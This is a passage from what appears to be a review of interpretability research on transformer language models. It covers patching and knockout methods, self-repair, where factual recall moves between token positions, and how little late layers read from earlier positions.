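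Liu and Chen propose rerunning the patched model with each later neuron held to the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the decision disappears. This check worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal.

Researchers dispute how often successful interventions in ordinary models rely on out-of-range activity. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues built an example in 2023, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues questioned how common such cases were. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. That test used distributed alignment search, which trains the patch until it produces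 the desired answer, and Liu and Chen had barred the search from the part of the state that normally carries the information. The risk is probably smaller for knockout, freezing and noise, because these methods don't adjust the intervention until it succeeds, but Liu and Chen did not test them.

### Compensation

A block can also have too little effect, because other parts of the model make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from unrelated prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without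 dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network and might have explained the redundancy.

By that estimate, a layer that contributes 1 point to the answer's score can appear to contribute only 0.3. Knockout can understate a route in the same way if a head after the blocked window retrieves the missing content.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate when a single head is removed, though the amount varies widely from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from the rescaling step before the final prediction, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and everything else ends up larger, including the evidence for the right answer. For one head, on the tokens where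 it mattered most, this happened in about 91% of cases when Rushing and Nanda replaced its output with one from unrelated text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros. Some apparent repair therefore comes from rescaling and involves no backup component.

Suggested ways to limit compensation by other components are to avoid replacing activations with zeros, hold the rescaling factor at its original value, and use path patching. Heimersheim and Nanda add that denoising can detect components that back each other up. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one in a clean run changes little, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. They also note that compensation is usually partial, so an important component is still likely to be detected. Noise and skipped attention are less affected by compensation, because no head above layer $k$ can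 fetch the original content from an earlier position. The feed-forward blocks and the rescaling can still hide part of the damage.

### Window length and metric

Blocking attention in a single layer may do little if the next layer can read the same content, which is a reason to block several at once. However, blocking several layers locates the read less precisely. Geva and colleagues block windows of layers that cover about a fifth of each model's depth. If a read happened only in layer 28 of GPT-2, blocking any nine-layer window centred on layers 24 to 32 would lower the answer's probability. Geva and colleagues also ran their experiments with windows of other lengths.

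Wider windows can make a peak look sharper as well as broader. Zhang and Nanda restored the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL, first one layer at a time and then in windows of three, five and ten layers. The joint patches had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. Several layers may do something together that none does alone, or the wider patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and attributing any result from a window to the whole window. Their experiment used patching, but knockout windows could produce the same kind of joint effect.

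The choice of metric can change which position appears to matter more. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise, the last token of a subject had 1.74 times as much effect as the middle tokens measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as much measured by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, because of the softmax, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. They prefer the logit difference, but a patch that merely damages the model can increase it by reducing the model's confidence in the wrong answer. They advise computing several metrics and checking the logits of the individual answers.

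Accuracy is the coarsest measure, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used it for their questions about capitals and their arithmetic problems. Suppose an intervention cuts the lead of "Rome" over its only serious rival from 5 logits to 0.5. Counting only those two answers, the probability of "Rome" falls from 99% to 62%, but the model still answers "Rome", so its accuracy does not change. Unchanged accuracy after noise in the late layers therefore shows that the model could answer without reading earlier positions in those layers, but not that it normally ignores them.

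## When does a recalled fact reach the position that answers?

The view that a transformer first gathers information across positions and then refines its prediction came largely from experiments on factual recall. In these experiments, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" names a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (the city it stands in), and the model should supply the attribute, "Seattle". The model produces the answer at the last position, several positions after the subject's name ends, so attention has to carry information between them. Researchers wanted to know in which layers this happens, and whether the attention heads move the subject's identity or the attribute itself.

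### Two sites in GPT models

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, adding noise to the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Restoring clean states one at a time brought the answer back at two sites. One was the last position in the last layers, which they found unsurprising, because the final state there determines the prediction. The other was the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Restoring the single state after layer 15 at that token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. (They number layers from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth.)

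Restoring the output of a single attention or feed-forward block had almost no effect, so outputs were restored ten layers at a time to find out which blocks were responsible. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, with the best window centred on layer 17 (27–48% of the model's depth), while restoring attention blocks recovered only 1.6. At the last position of the prompt, attention blocks had their largest effect, about 8 points, in a window centred on layer 32 (58–79% of the model's depth).

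Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the feed-forward blocks by restoring a clean state at the subject's last token, then holding the later feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, which supports the view that they act through the feed-forward blocks above them. Holding the attention outputs instead did not remove the effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the last position.

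They also rewrote the weights of a single feed-forward layer, for instance so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. The edits generalized best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the subject's last token at around layer 18. This is weaker support than it looks because, as Geva and colleagues point out, Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing a layer can change a fact even when tracing had not located the fact there.

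The last token of the name was not always decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the model retrieved the manufacturer at "Windows", and the information seemed to pass through attention at "Media". The fact apparently moved between positions before it reached the end of the prompt.

### Cutting the last position off

To find out when the last position reads the subject and the relation, Geva and colleagues used knockout on the same 48-layer GPT-2 and on GPT-J, applying it to about a fifth of each model's layers at a time. In one set of runs they blocked the last position from reading the subject's tokens. In another they blocked it from reading all the other earlier tokens, which they treated as the relation.

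Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. These are relative changes, so a 60% drop takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.20. A separate measure, based on how strongly the prediction responds to each state, gave a similar order, with the relation words mattering mainly in the first few layers and the subject's tokens staying relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the network.

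Several checks tested whether the setup had produced this order. The subject's information moved in the same range of layers whether the subject came at the start of the prompt, as in "Beats Music is owned by", or after some of the relation words, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in". Blocking windows of one to 21 layers gave the same two peaks, except that blocking the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 had no visible effect, which suggests that several layers share that transfer. When Geva and colleagues blocked every subject token except one in GPT-2, the answer usually survived if the unblocked token was the last one in the name, and otherwise lost 50–100% of its probability.

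The size of the effect is less certain than the order. In these models, blocking attention to the first position hurts the prediction whichever token is there. When Geva and colleagues left that position unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the loss in probability from blocking the relation words between layers 5 and 20 fell from about 20% to under 5%. The loss still peaked clearly for both subject and relation words, but part of the original loss was unrelated to the fact being recalled.

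### Enrichment, transfer and extraction

Geva and colleagues combined these results into a three-stage account. In the first stage, early layers add related information to the subject's state. To see what a state contains, the researchers decoded it as if it were the model's final state and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the tokens for the state at the end of "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Tony", "Stark" and "armor". They then measured the share of the 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above other positions. Cancelling ten early feed-forward layers at that token reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

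Decoding of this kind is only approximate, especially in early layers, but it suggests that a subject at the start of a prompt accumulates many attributes before the model has any information about which one the prompt will require, because the mask hides the later words. Of the contents involved in recall, these attributes come closest to being available for many uses. One later position could read Iron Man's publisher from the subject's state, and another could read his real name from the same state. However, the knockout runs tested only one reading position at a time, with one relation.

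In the second stage, information about the relation reaches the last position. The relation words need little processing beforehand. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the states that certain positions had held at earlier layers, a partial form of freezing. When the relation words were raw embeddings, attention produced the answer in about 5% of prompts, and when their states came from after the first layer, it did so in 59%. Using old states at the subject did more harm, reducing the rate by up to half. The later attention layers therefore depended on what the feed-forward blocks had added to the subject over many layers.

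In the third stage, heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the attribute from the subject. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever an attention block's update to the last position, decoded by itself, had the model's answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 and 77% in GPT-J. Feed-forward blocks did the same for 31% and 41%. Blocking either the subject or the relation words cut the attention figure for GPT-2 to about 30%.

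When a head extracted the answer from the subject's state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from that state, so the head was not simply copying it. Some of the knowledge can come from the heads' own weights. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights directly linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. For example, one head in layer 33 links "ito", from the baseball player Barry Zito, to "pitcher".

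Meng and colleagues hold that late attention copies a fact that the feed-forward blocks have already recalled, whereas Geva and colleagues hold that attention heads extract the answer. If heads do extract it, the answer may first become prominent at the last position, where only the remaining layers can use it. This account leaves some prompts unexplained, because for about a third of them in GPT-2 no attention layer ranked the answer first.

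### The same test in other languages

Both of those studies used English prompts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, repeated the knockout on Llama-3.2-3B, a multilingual model with 28 layers, using a window of six layers (21% of the depth). They collected 2,862 verified prompts in six languages, covering ten relations such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument. They also marked the relation words by hand, whereas Geva and colleagues had counted everything outside the subject as the relation.

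Cutting off either the subject or the relation caused damage in layers 10–20 (36% to 75% of the depth), and the pattern was very similar for English and non-English prompts. Decoding the last position gave compatible results. At layer 16, the top token was the relation word, or an English equivalent, in 43% of English prompts and 33% of non-English prompts. Extraction of the English answer started to rise at layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, regardless of the prompt's language.

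For non-English prompts, a further step followed at the last position after that. In the cases the model got right, the answer ranked first in English at around layer 21, and the feed-forward blocks of layers 22–27 then converted it to the language of the prompt. In 22% of the failures, the model had reached the right English answer by that point but converted it incorrectly. Lu and colleagues added a fixed vector to the last position at layer 21, computed from the difference between translation prompts and recall prompts. This raised the share of English answers that the model converted correctly from 40% to 68%. So a later process can use the recalled content after it arrives, although in this case that process runs at the same position. The study covers a single model with only about three billion parameters.

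Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested English and ten other languages on XGLM (32 layers), EuroLLM (42 layers) and mT5 (24 encoder and 24 decoder layers). They blocked information flow across windows of about 18% of each model's layers. In all three models, the flow from the subject to the last position mattered most in the later layers. Information from the relation words did not reliably come first. In XGLM, blocking it did the most damage in the early layers, but it continued to matter until the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, the damage peaked twice, once early and once late.

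The non-subject words include more than the relation, so Fierro and colleagues did not think knockout could show whether the relation or the subject reaches the last position first. They used patching to separate the two, taking the last position's state from "The capital of France is" and inserting it into "The language spoken in Germany is" at the same layer. At some middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, the model then answered "Berlin". The state already specified that the prompt was about a capital but did not yet contain France, so the later layers retrieved the capital of Germany. Patching at higher layers produced "Paris".

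The same method showed that the language of the answer reaches the last position after the relation but before the recalled fact. Patching the last position's state from an English prompt into a prompt about a different country in another language often made the model answer correctly for the second prompt's subject, but in English. In EuroLLM this happened in 76% of the Korean cases and 16% of the Vietnamese ones. The last position thus seems to combine the relation with the language first and apply them to the subject late.

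mT5 is an instructive exception, because its decoder reads the finished states of a separate encoder. There the relation and the language reached the answering position at around the same layers, and the subject arrived only after layer 15 of 24. Fierro and colleagues suggest a reason. The encoder's states are the same for every decoder layer, so the decoder gains nothing by reading them early. In a decoder-only model the earlier positions change from layer to layer, and training can teach the last position to read each one when the relevant content is clearest. If they are right, the timing of the transfer reflects when the sources become useful, and late attention is quite able to fetch content from other positions.

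The multilingual models also differed in where they extracted the answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, late feed-forward blocks extracted it in many languages without any earlier extraction by attention, while attention did most of the extraction for English. In XGLM, causal tracing did not find the early feed-forward site at the subject.

### Assembling the subject in Qwen and DeepSeek models

The subject's last token also has to receive information from other positions, because the subject's name may span several tokens. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models at this token, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, restoring early feed-forward outputs had the largest effect, as in the earlier work. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs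 had a larger effect, concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers.

The holding test contradicted this, because the effect hardly changed when Choe and colleagues held the attention outputs in these layers at their corrupted values. They attributed the result to the test itself and ran a third one, setting either attention or feed-forward updates at that token to zero over five layers and counting how many of the tokens decoded from the model fitted the subject. Attention again mattered more than the feed-forward updates in the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

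The earlier paper *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) faced the same conflict and resolved it the other way. It found that the earliest attention layers in GPT-J had a strong effect at the last subject token, probably because the model was recognising the name as a unit. But holding attention fixed did not weaken the result, so the paper concluded that attention was not an important mediator of recall.

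The design of the holding test may explain both outcomes. The test restores a clean state at one token and leaves the rest of the subject's name corrupted. An attention head at that token that gathers the other parts of the name already receives corrupted input, so forcing its output to the corrupted value changes little. The test can detect heads that matter for processing the token's own state, but it is poorly suited to detecting heads that matter for collecting information from other tokens. On this reading, early attention in Qwen models may well be important for putting the name together.

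The finding of Choe and colleagues therefore adds to the account of Geva and colleagues without changing the part about the later transfer to the answering position. Their DeepSeek model is derived from Qwen, so the two models are closer to one family than to two independent cases.

### How deep the critical layers lie

The models have between 24 and 48 layers, so the table gives each layer as a percentage of the model's depth to make comparison easier. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, which can shift a figure by up to four percentage points.

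| Model | Measurement | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B (28 layers) | Attention at the subject's last token has its largest effect | fourth | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token recover the answer best | 13–22 | 27–48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | Cutting the last position off from subject or relation does most damage | 10–20 | 36–75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | Extraction of the English answer rises to its peak | 15–21 | 54–79% |
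| GPT-2 XL (48) | Attention at the last position recovers the answer best | 28–37 | 58–79% |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Most heads whose weights link subject and answer | 24–45 | about 50–95% |
| mT5 decoder (24) | The subject reaches the answering position | after 15 | beyond 63% |

The critical window for the subject often lies past the midpoint of the model, so "early and middle layers" only loosely describes where information moves between positions. That description fits the assembly of the subject's name and, in the GPT models, much of the relation's transfer. The step that produces the answer mostly happens between about half and four-fifths of the depth, which overlaps with the late layers if "late" means the final 30–50%. These experiments support a sequence of steps, followed by some final layers in which the last position works mainly on what it has already collected.

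The boundaries are also imprecise, because each knockout window covers about a fifth of the model's layers and a peak could lie up to a tenth of the depth to either side of the window's centre. For most of the prompts, the model answers correctly and the answer comes immediately after the prompt. Facts the model recalls less reliably might take a different route or arrive later.

The models are small by current standards. Meng and colleagues compared GPT-2 models with GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers, and noticed that the influential attention layers came earlier in the larger model. If that trend continues, the window in much larger models may lie closer to the middle, but none of these studies measured it in models that large.

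## How much do late layers depend on other positions?

The recall experiments traced only facts about a named subject to the position that had to supply them. Two studies tested late layers more broadly, by altering all earlier positions at once or by disabling a layer at all of them. They give good evidence that later positions seldom use what late layers compute at earlier positions. The evidence that late layers stop reading from other positions is weaker and varies with the task.

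### Altering every earlier position

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested models with six or seven billion parameters, without retraining them. They gave Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B the 194 questions about capitals, 1,000 questions from SQuAD, whose answers are phrases from an accompanying paragraph, and 100 CNN and Daily Mail news articles to summarise. These models did very badly at arithmetic, so the researchers used Llemma-7B, a model trained further on mathematics, for sums of two or three single-digit numbers with single-digit answers, such as "1+2+3=". Llemma normally got about 80% of the two-term sums and about 50% of the three-term sums right.

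On capitals, freezing the earlier positions did not reduce accuracy when it began at about layer 15 of 32 or later. Noise did not reduce it when it began at about layers 20–25 or later. Starting either intervention at much earlier layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. In nearly every case accuracy recovered suddenly at one layer, which ranged from layer 8 (Llama2-7B with freezing) to layer 25 (Yi-6B with shuffled states).

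Replacing "Italy" with "France" gave a similarly sharp boundary. The models still answered "Rome" when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz made the swap in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" when they made it lower down. So by about two-thirds of the depth, information about the country had already moved to other positions. This agrees with the recall experiments, in which information about the subject moved to the last position mostly between half and four-fifths of the depth.

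The other tasks gave a less uniform picture. The table shows the layer from which each intervention no longer lowered the model's normal score.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | all three | about 15 | about 20–25 | about 20–25 |
| SQuAD | Llama2-7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | about 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi-6B | about 25 | never | never |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | about 30 | never | never |
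| News summaries | Llama2-7B | about 20 | never | never |
| News summaries | Mistral-7B | never, but close | never | never |
| News summaries | Yi-6B | top layers | unclear | unclear |
| Arithmetic | Llemma-7B | about 16 | last 10% of layers | never |

The entries for Yi-6B on summaries are unclear because the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about them.

Freezing fails most clearly with Mistral-7B on SQuAD. The model needed nearly all of its layers to keep updating the paragraph and the question, whereas Llama2-7B answered the same questions slightly better than normal when the interventions came late. The difference therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz do not explain it.

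Llama2-7B wrote normal summaries when its earlier positions were frozen from layer 20 onward, but much worse ones when noise replaced them, even near the top layers. Its late layers must have kept reading other positions, although the content they read was already there by layer 20. The model has to return to the article for each new point in a summary, while naming a capital takes one fact. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also scored summaries differently, by their overlap with a reference text, which can detect damage that accuracy misses.

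Arithmetic tolerates freezing but depends most strongly on other positions. Freezing did no harm from the middle of Llemma-7B onwards, but noise was harmless only in about the last three layers, and accuracy rose steadily with depth instead of jumping at one layer. Skipping the attention blocks reduced Llemma to chance in every case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to use attention throughout because every token of a sum is critical. That can't fully explain the failure in the last few layers, where noise at the earlier positions did no harm. Skipping attention also prevents the current position from reading its own state, which may have caused the failure. The noise result alone shows that Llemma read the terms of the sum, or something computed from them, until about layer 29.

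### Skipping one layer at earlier positions

Csordás and colleagues studied a much larger model, the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, on ten problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model at earlier positions noticeably changed the updates that later layers computed at the following positions. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed those updates, except for some layers at the very top. It also changed the model's predictions at the following positions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did.

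The drop that Csordás and colleagues found is sharp and comes near the middle, where about 40 layers still remain. Higher layers have fewer layers left to affect, but that would explain a gradual decline, not a sharp one. The architecture does not impose a boundary there, so training must have produced it. The exception at the top may come from a single unusual position, since the researchers plotted only the largest effect.

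In another version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at every position, including the one making the prediction. Layers in the second half then affected the output about as much as those in the first half, but skipping one of them had little effect on what the other late layers added. The researchers infer that late layers do important work on the current prediction, largely independently of one another.

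They also measured how much attention adds to the residual stream by dividing the length of the attention block's update by the length of the stream it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the layers, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few. The same ratio for feed-forward blocks also fell, but less steeply.

Part of such a fall can occur because the residual stream grows longer as layers add to it. Suppose its length is 100 at layer 20 and 400 at layer 60, and attention adds a vector of length 10 each time. The ratio drops from 10% to 2.5%, although attention's update is the same length. Csordás and colleagues note that a model could compensate by learning larger weights in its late layers, but that training usually penalises large weights. The length of an update also doesn't indicate where its content came from, since a head can write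 a long vector after reading only its own position, or a short one that carries a decisive digit from elsewhere. The fall in attention's contribution is consistent with less movement between positions, but only the interventions test for that directly.

The residual-erasure test, which replaces the state at one position with an average state, located the same boundary. When Csordás and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B a sum, erasing any of the terms mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards. The result was less tidy for a question that required combining two facts, but there was again no sign that the second half of the model used the erased tokens.

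This seems to contradict the result for Llemma, which needed the earlier positions almost to the end. Both results could hold if a model combines the terms at intermediate positions by its middle layers and reads the results late, because it would then pass the erasure test and fail the noise test. The results could also differ because the models are different, or because random vectors are more disruptive than an average state.

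The erasure test also gives evidence on whether models work through a problem in successive layers. If a model needed the result of one step before it could start the next, the terms used in later steps should stay important up to higher layers. In the Llama models they did not. Csordás and colleagues then computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. They did this for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 20 questions at each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

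### Gathering, then refining

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interpret their results as two phases, in which a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then consolidates it at the current position. Csordás and colleagues view the second phase similarly, with late layers mainly refining next-token probabilities.

Csordás and colleagues found evidence for refinement by decoding the state after each layer as if it were the last. Around the middle, the decoded prediction began to approach the model's final one, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens began to rise sharply. The direction of each layer's update changed there too. If the stream is $(10, 0)$, an update of $(1, 0)$ strengthens what is there, $(-1, 0)$ erases some of it, and $(0, 1)$ adds something new. Updates in the later part of the first half mostly pointed against the stream, while those in the second half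 mostly pointed along with it. This change coincided with the drop in influence on later positions.

The two-phase account contains two separate claims. The first is that late layers at earlier positions contribute little to later positions. The freezing and layer-skipping results support this across several models, with Mistral-7B on SQuAD as the main exception. The second is that late layers no longer need to read earlier positions. The results on capitals support this, but those on summaries and arithmetic count against it.

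A two-phase division might result from training models to predict the next token at every position, including those inside a question, where the words are often hard to guess. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training 244-million-parameter models from scratch on mathematics problems. A standard transformer used more of its layers on the answer when it was not trained to predict the question. MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, used more of its depth even when it was trained to predict the question. These comparisons rest on a few individual examples. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, leaving the question out of the training target made no difference, so the pattern may be hard to change once a model has acquired it.

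Another explanation is that many layers do roughly the same thing. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that few layers in language models build on the output of earlier ones, and that most act as something close to an ensemble, in which each layer makes a similar small correction and the results average out. This agrees with the finding that late layers work almost independently of one another. Skipping single layers could understate the combined effect of such a group, but freezing, which tests the late layers jointly, also did little harm in most models.

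The layer-skipping results for Llama 3.1 70B come from only ten mathematics problems, and the summarization results from only 100 articles. The tests on capitals and sums require answers of a few tokens, so late layers have little need for information from other positions. The models in the earlier study date from 2023, and most of the larger study's main tests used a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or reason at length.

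### Newer models and reasoning models

Csordás and colleagues found the same boundary in Llama 3.1 8B and in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in any of these studies. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, every layer mattered somewhat more to later predictions, but the contrast between the two halves remained. The contrast was weaker in the Qwen 3 models, which also used earlier tokens up to higher layers in the erasure test.

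Qwen 3 32B differed from the other models. Its early layers hardly built on one another's output from earlier positions. Integration across positions began around layer 40 of 64, where the results of all the previous layers suddenly became important, and a single layer seemed to transfer most of them. After that, skipping late layers again had little effect on later positions. The gathering phase comes at about 60% of the depth in this model, so the order of the phases may generalise better than their location.

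Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and to reasoning models that DeepSeek had derived from them. In both kinds of model, and at every size, layers in the second half had much less influence on later computation than those in the first half. The pattern was the same for easy and hard tasks, from choosing a plausible end to a sentence to solving problems from a high-school mathematics contest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models probably owe their better results to reasoning over longer texts, not to deeper computation at each token.

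Hu and colleagues also estimated the depth of the boundary, but the results depend heavily on the measure. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the layers' updates began to align with the residual stream at 73% of the depth. The decoded prediction came close to the final one at 91% by one criterion and 94% by another. For the reasoning model based on it, the figures were 67%, 88% and 92%. They acknowledge that the measures are simple and somewhat unstable; for the smallest reasoning model, one measure put the boundary in the second layer. All of these measures track how the state at one position develops, so they show when a prediction settles, which may be well after the position has finished collecting information.

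The pattern also appears outside text and next-token prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) applied the layer-skipping test to 26 protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids. Many of them learn by filling in hidden amino acids instead of predicting the next one, and their positions can read in both directions. For these models, the test skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at other positions, where the amino acids were hidden. Late layers again had weak effects on other positions, and in the ESM2 family the contrast with earlier layers grew with model size. The main exception was ESM3, a model that also handles protein structure, in which the weakest effects were mostly in the earliest layers. The one-way mask therefore does not explain why late layers have little effect on other positions. The test used only 40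 proteins for most models, and it measured how late layers affect other positions, not how much they read from them.

### Removing late layers altogether

Layer pruning deletes whole layers and connects the ones that remain. It is a cruder test than freezing because a deleted layer can neither read other positions nor process the current one. If a pruned model still answers correctly, the remaining layers do enough of both.

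Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned models of 32 to 80 layers. For each number of layers to remove, they deleted the block of that length whose input and output states were most similar at the last token, then trained the model a little more to repair the join. The most similar blocks were usually deep in the network. Deleting the deepest layers, except the last one, worked almost as well after further training.

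They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Accuracy held up until the pruning reached a threshold, then fell to the level of random guessing. The threshold was 45–55% of the layers for the Llama-2 family, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen family. Llama-2-70B could therefore lose nearly half of its 80 layers and still answer questions using knowledge from training.

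By contrast, removing any layers lowered the score on GSM8K, which tests mathematics, and on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a plausible continuation. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store and retrieve knowledge while deeper ones carry out higher-level computation, such as mathematical reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) draws a similar division from its own pruning experiments, and reports that the result depends strongly on the task, the metric and the model.

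The damage on GSM8K does not by itself show that late layers exchange information between positions. On problems from the same collection, Csordás and colleagues found that late layers mattered for the current token but barely affected later positions. Pruning may therefore hurt mathematics mainly because it removes local processing, or because it removes late reads of earlier positions like those Llemma needed. Only tests that separate the current position from earlier ones can distinguish these possibilities. MMLU is also an easy case for the refining phase, since the model only has to rank four letters, and losing precision in its other probabilities does not affect its score.

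### Single tokens and borrowed states

Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, studied how one language model can best pass information to another, and tested how much individual positions matter. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU questions, set either one token's state or all the others to zero after a chosen layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The last token became the most critical in the later layers, as the two-phase account predicts. However, a state of zeros is unlike anything the model normally processes, and removing a single earlier token has the same weakness as erasure.

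Their next experiment shows more directly when a position can use information from others. Shi and colleagues had one copy of a model read a passage and another copy read only the question, then placed the first copy's states in front of the second copy's. This worked when the states came from early layers and went into early layers. Performance dropped sharply when they went into late layers, so the few remaining layers could not extract what the question required.

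They had more success transferring keys and values, which each layer of the second copy could read alongside its own. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69 when they shared the keys and values of 70% of the layers, compared with 0.74 when one model read everything and 0.19 when the second copy had only the question. Unbroken runs of layers worked best when they came from the middle. The first copy computed these keys and values without seeing the question, so they had to be useful for whatever the second copy was asked. The content useful to other positions seems to be concentrated in the middle layers, at least for questions about a passage.

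### Hiding the prompt from the top layers

These results also have a practical use, since storing keys and values for a long prompt takes a lot of memory and late layers may not need them. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes a method that stops updating a prompt's early tokens in deeper layers, on the reasoning that their information has already moved forward.

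Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, went further and hid the prompt from the top layers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 178,500 examples of instructions and answers, passing prompt tokens through only the first $K$ of 32 layers and generated tokens through all 32. Above layer $K$, a generated token can therefore read other generated tokens but no part of the prompt, except for a marker at the start of the text.

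The table gives average scores across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics and instruction-following.

| Layers that can read the prompt | Average score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| all 32 | 51.4 | 46.6 |
| 28 | 51.3 | 46.6 |
| 24 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 42.9 |

With 16 layers, the average fell to 45.4. Losing the prompt in the top quarter of the layers thus barely lowered the average, though mathematics and instruction-following declined slightly. Code depended on the prompt least, and mathematics was among the tasks that depended on it in the most layers.

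The marker at the start mattered more than its content would suggest. Without it, the average at $K = 24$ dropped to 49.1. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read needs somewhere harmless to put its weight. Geva and her co-authors similarly found that blocking attention to the first position harmed GPT models whichever token was there. Late layers may therefore appear to depend on other positions partly because they need a stable place to put unused attention.

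Oh and colleagues retrained the model under the new rule, so the result shows that it can learn to do without the prompt in its top layers. An ordinary model may still use the prompt there. The researchers tested only one model size, and they caution that small gaps in the averages do not prove that the two versions are equivalent.

In a further variant, generated tokens also could not read one another above layer 24, so each could read only itself and the marker. The average fell from 51.2 to 47.2, and scores fell in every category. Top layers therefore do use other positions, but mainly the words the model has just written. This could explain part of the damage that noise did to the summaries written by Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states of all previous tokens, including those of the summary so far as well as the article.

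## Which tasks still move information between positions in late layers?

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found failures on summaries and sums, which show that late layers sometimes need information from other positions. Intervening on every earlier position at once can't identify what the late layers read there, but studies that follow a single task through a model can. Some of these studies find that positions still read from each other in the last quarter of the layers. Others find that this ends near the middle, even in tasks that seem to require late reading.

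### Copying a name in GPT-2 small

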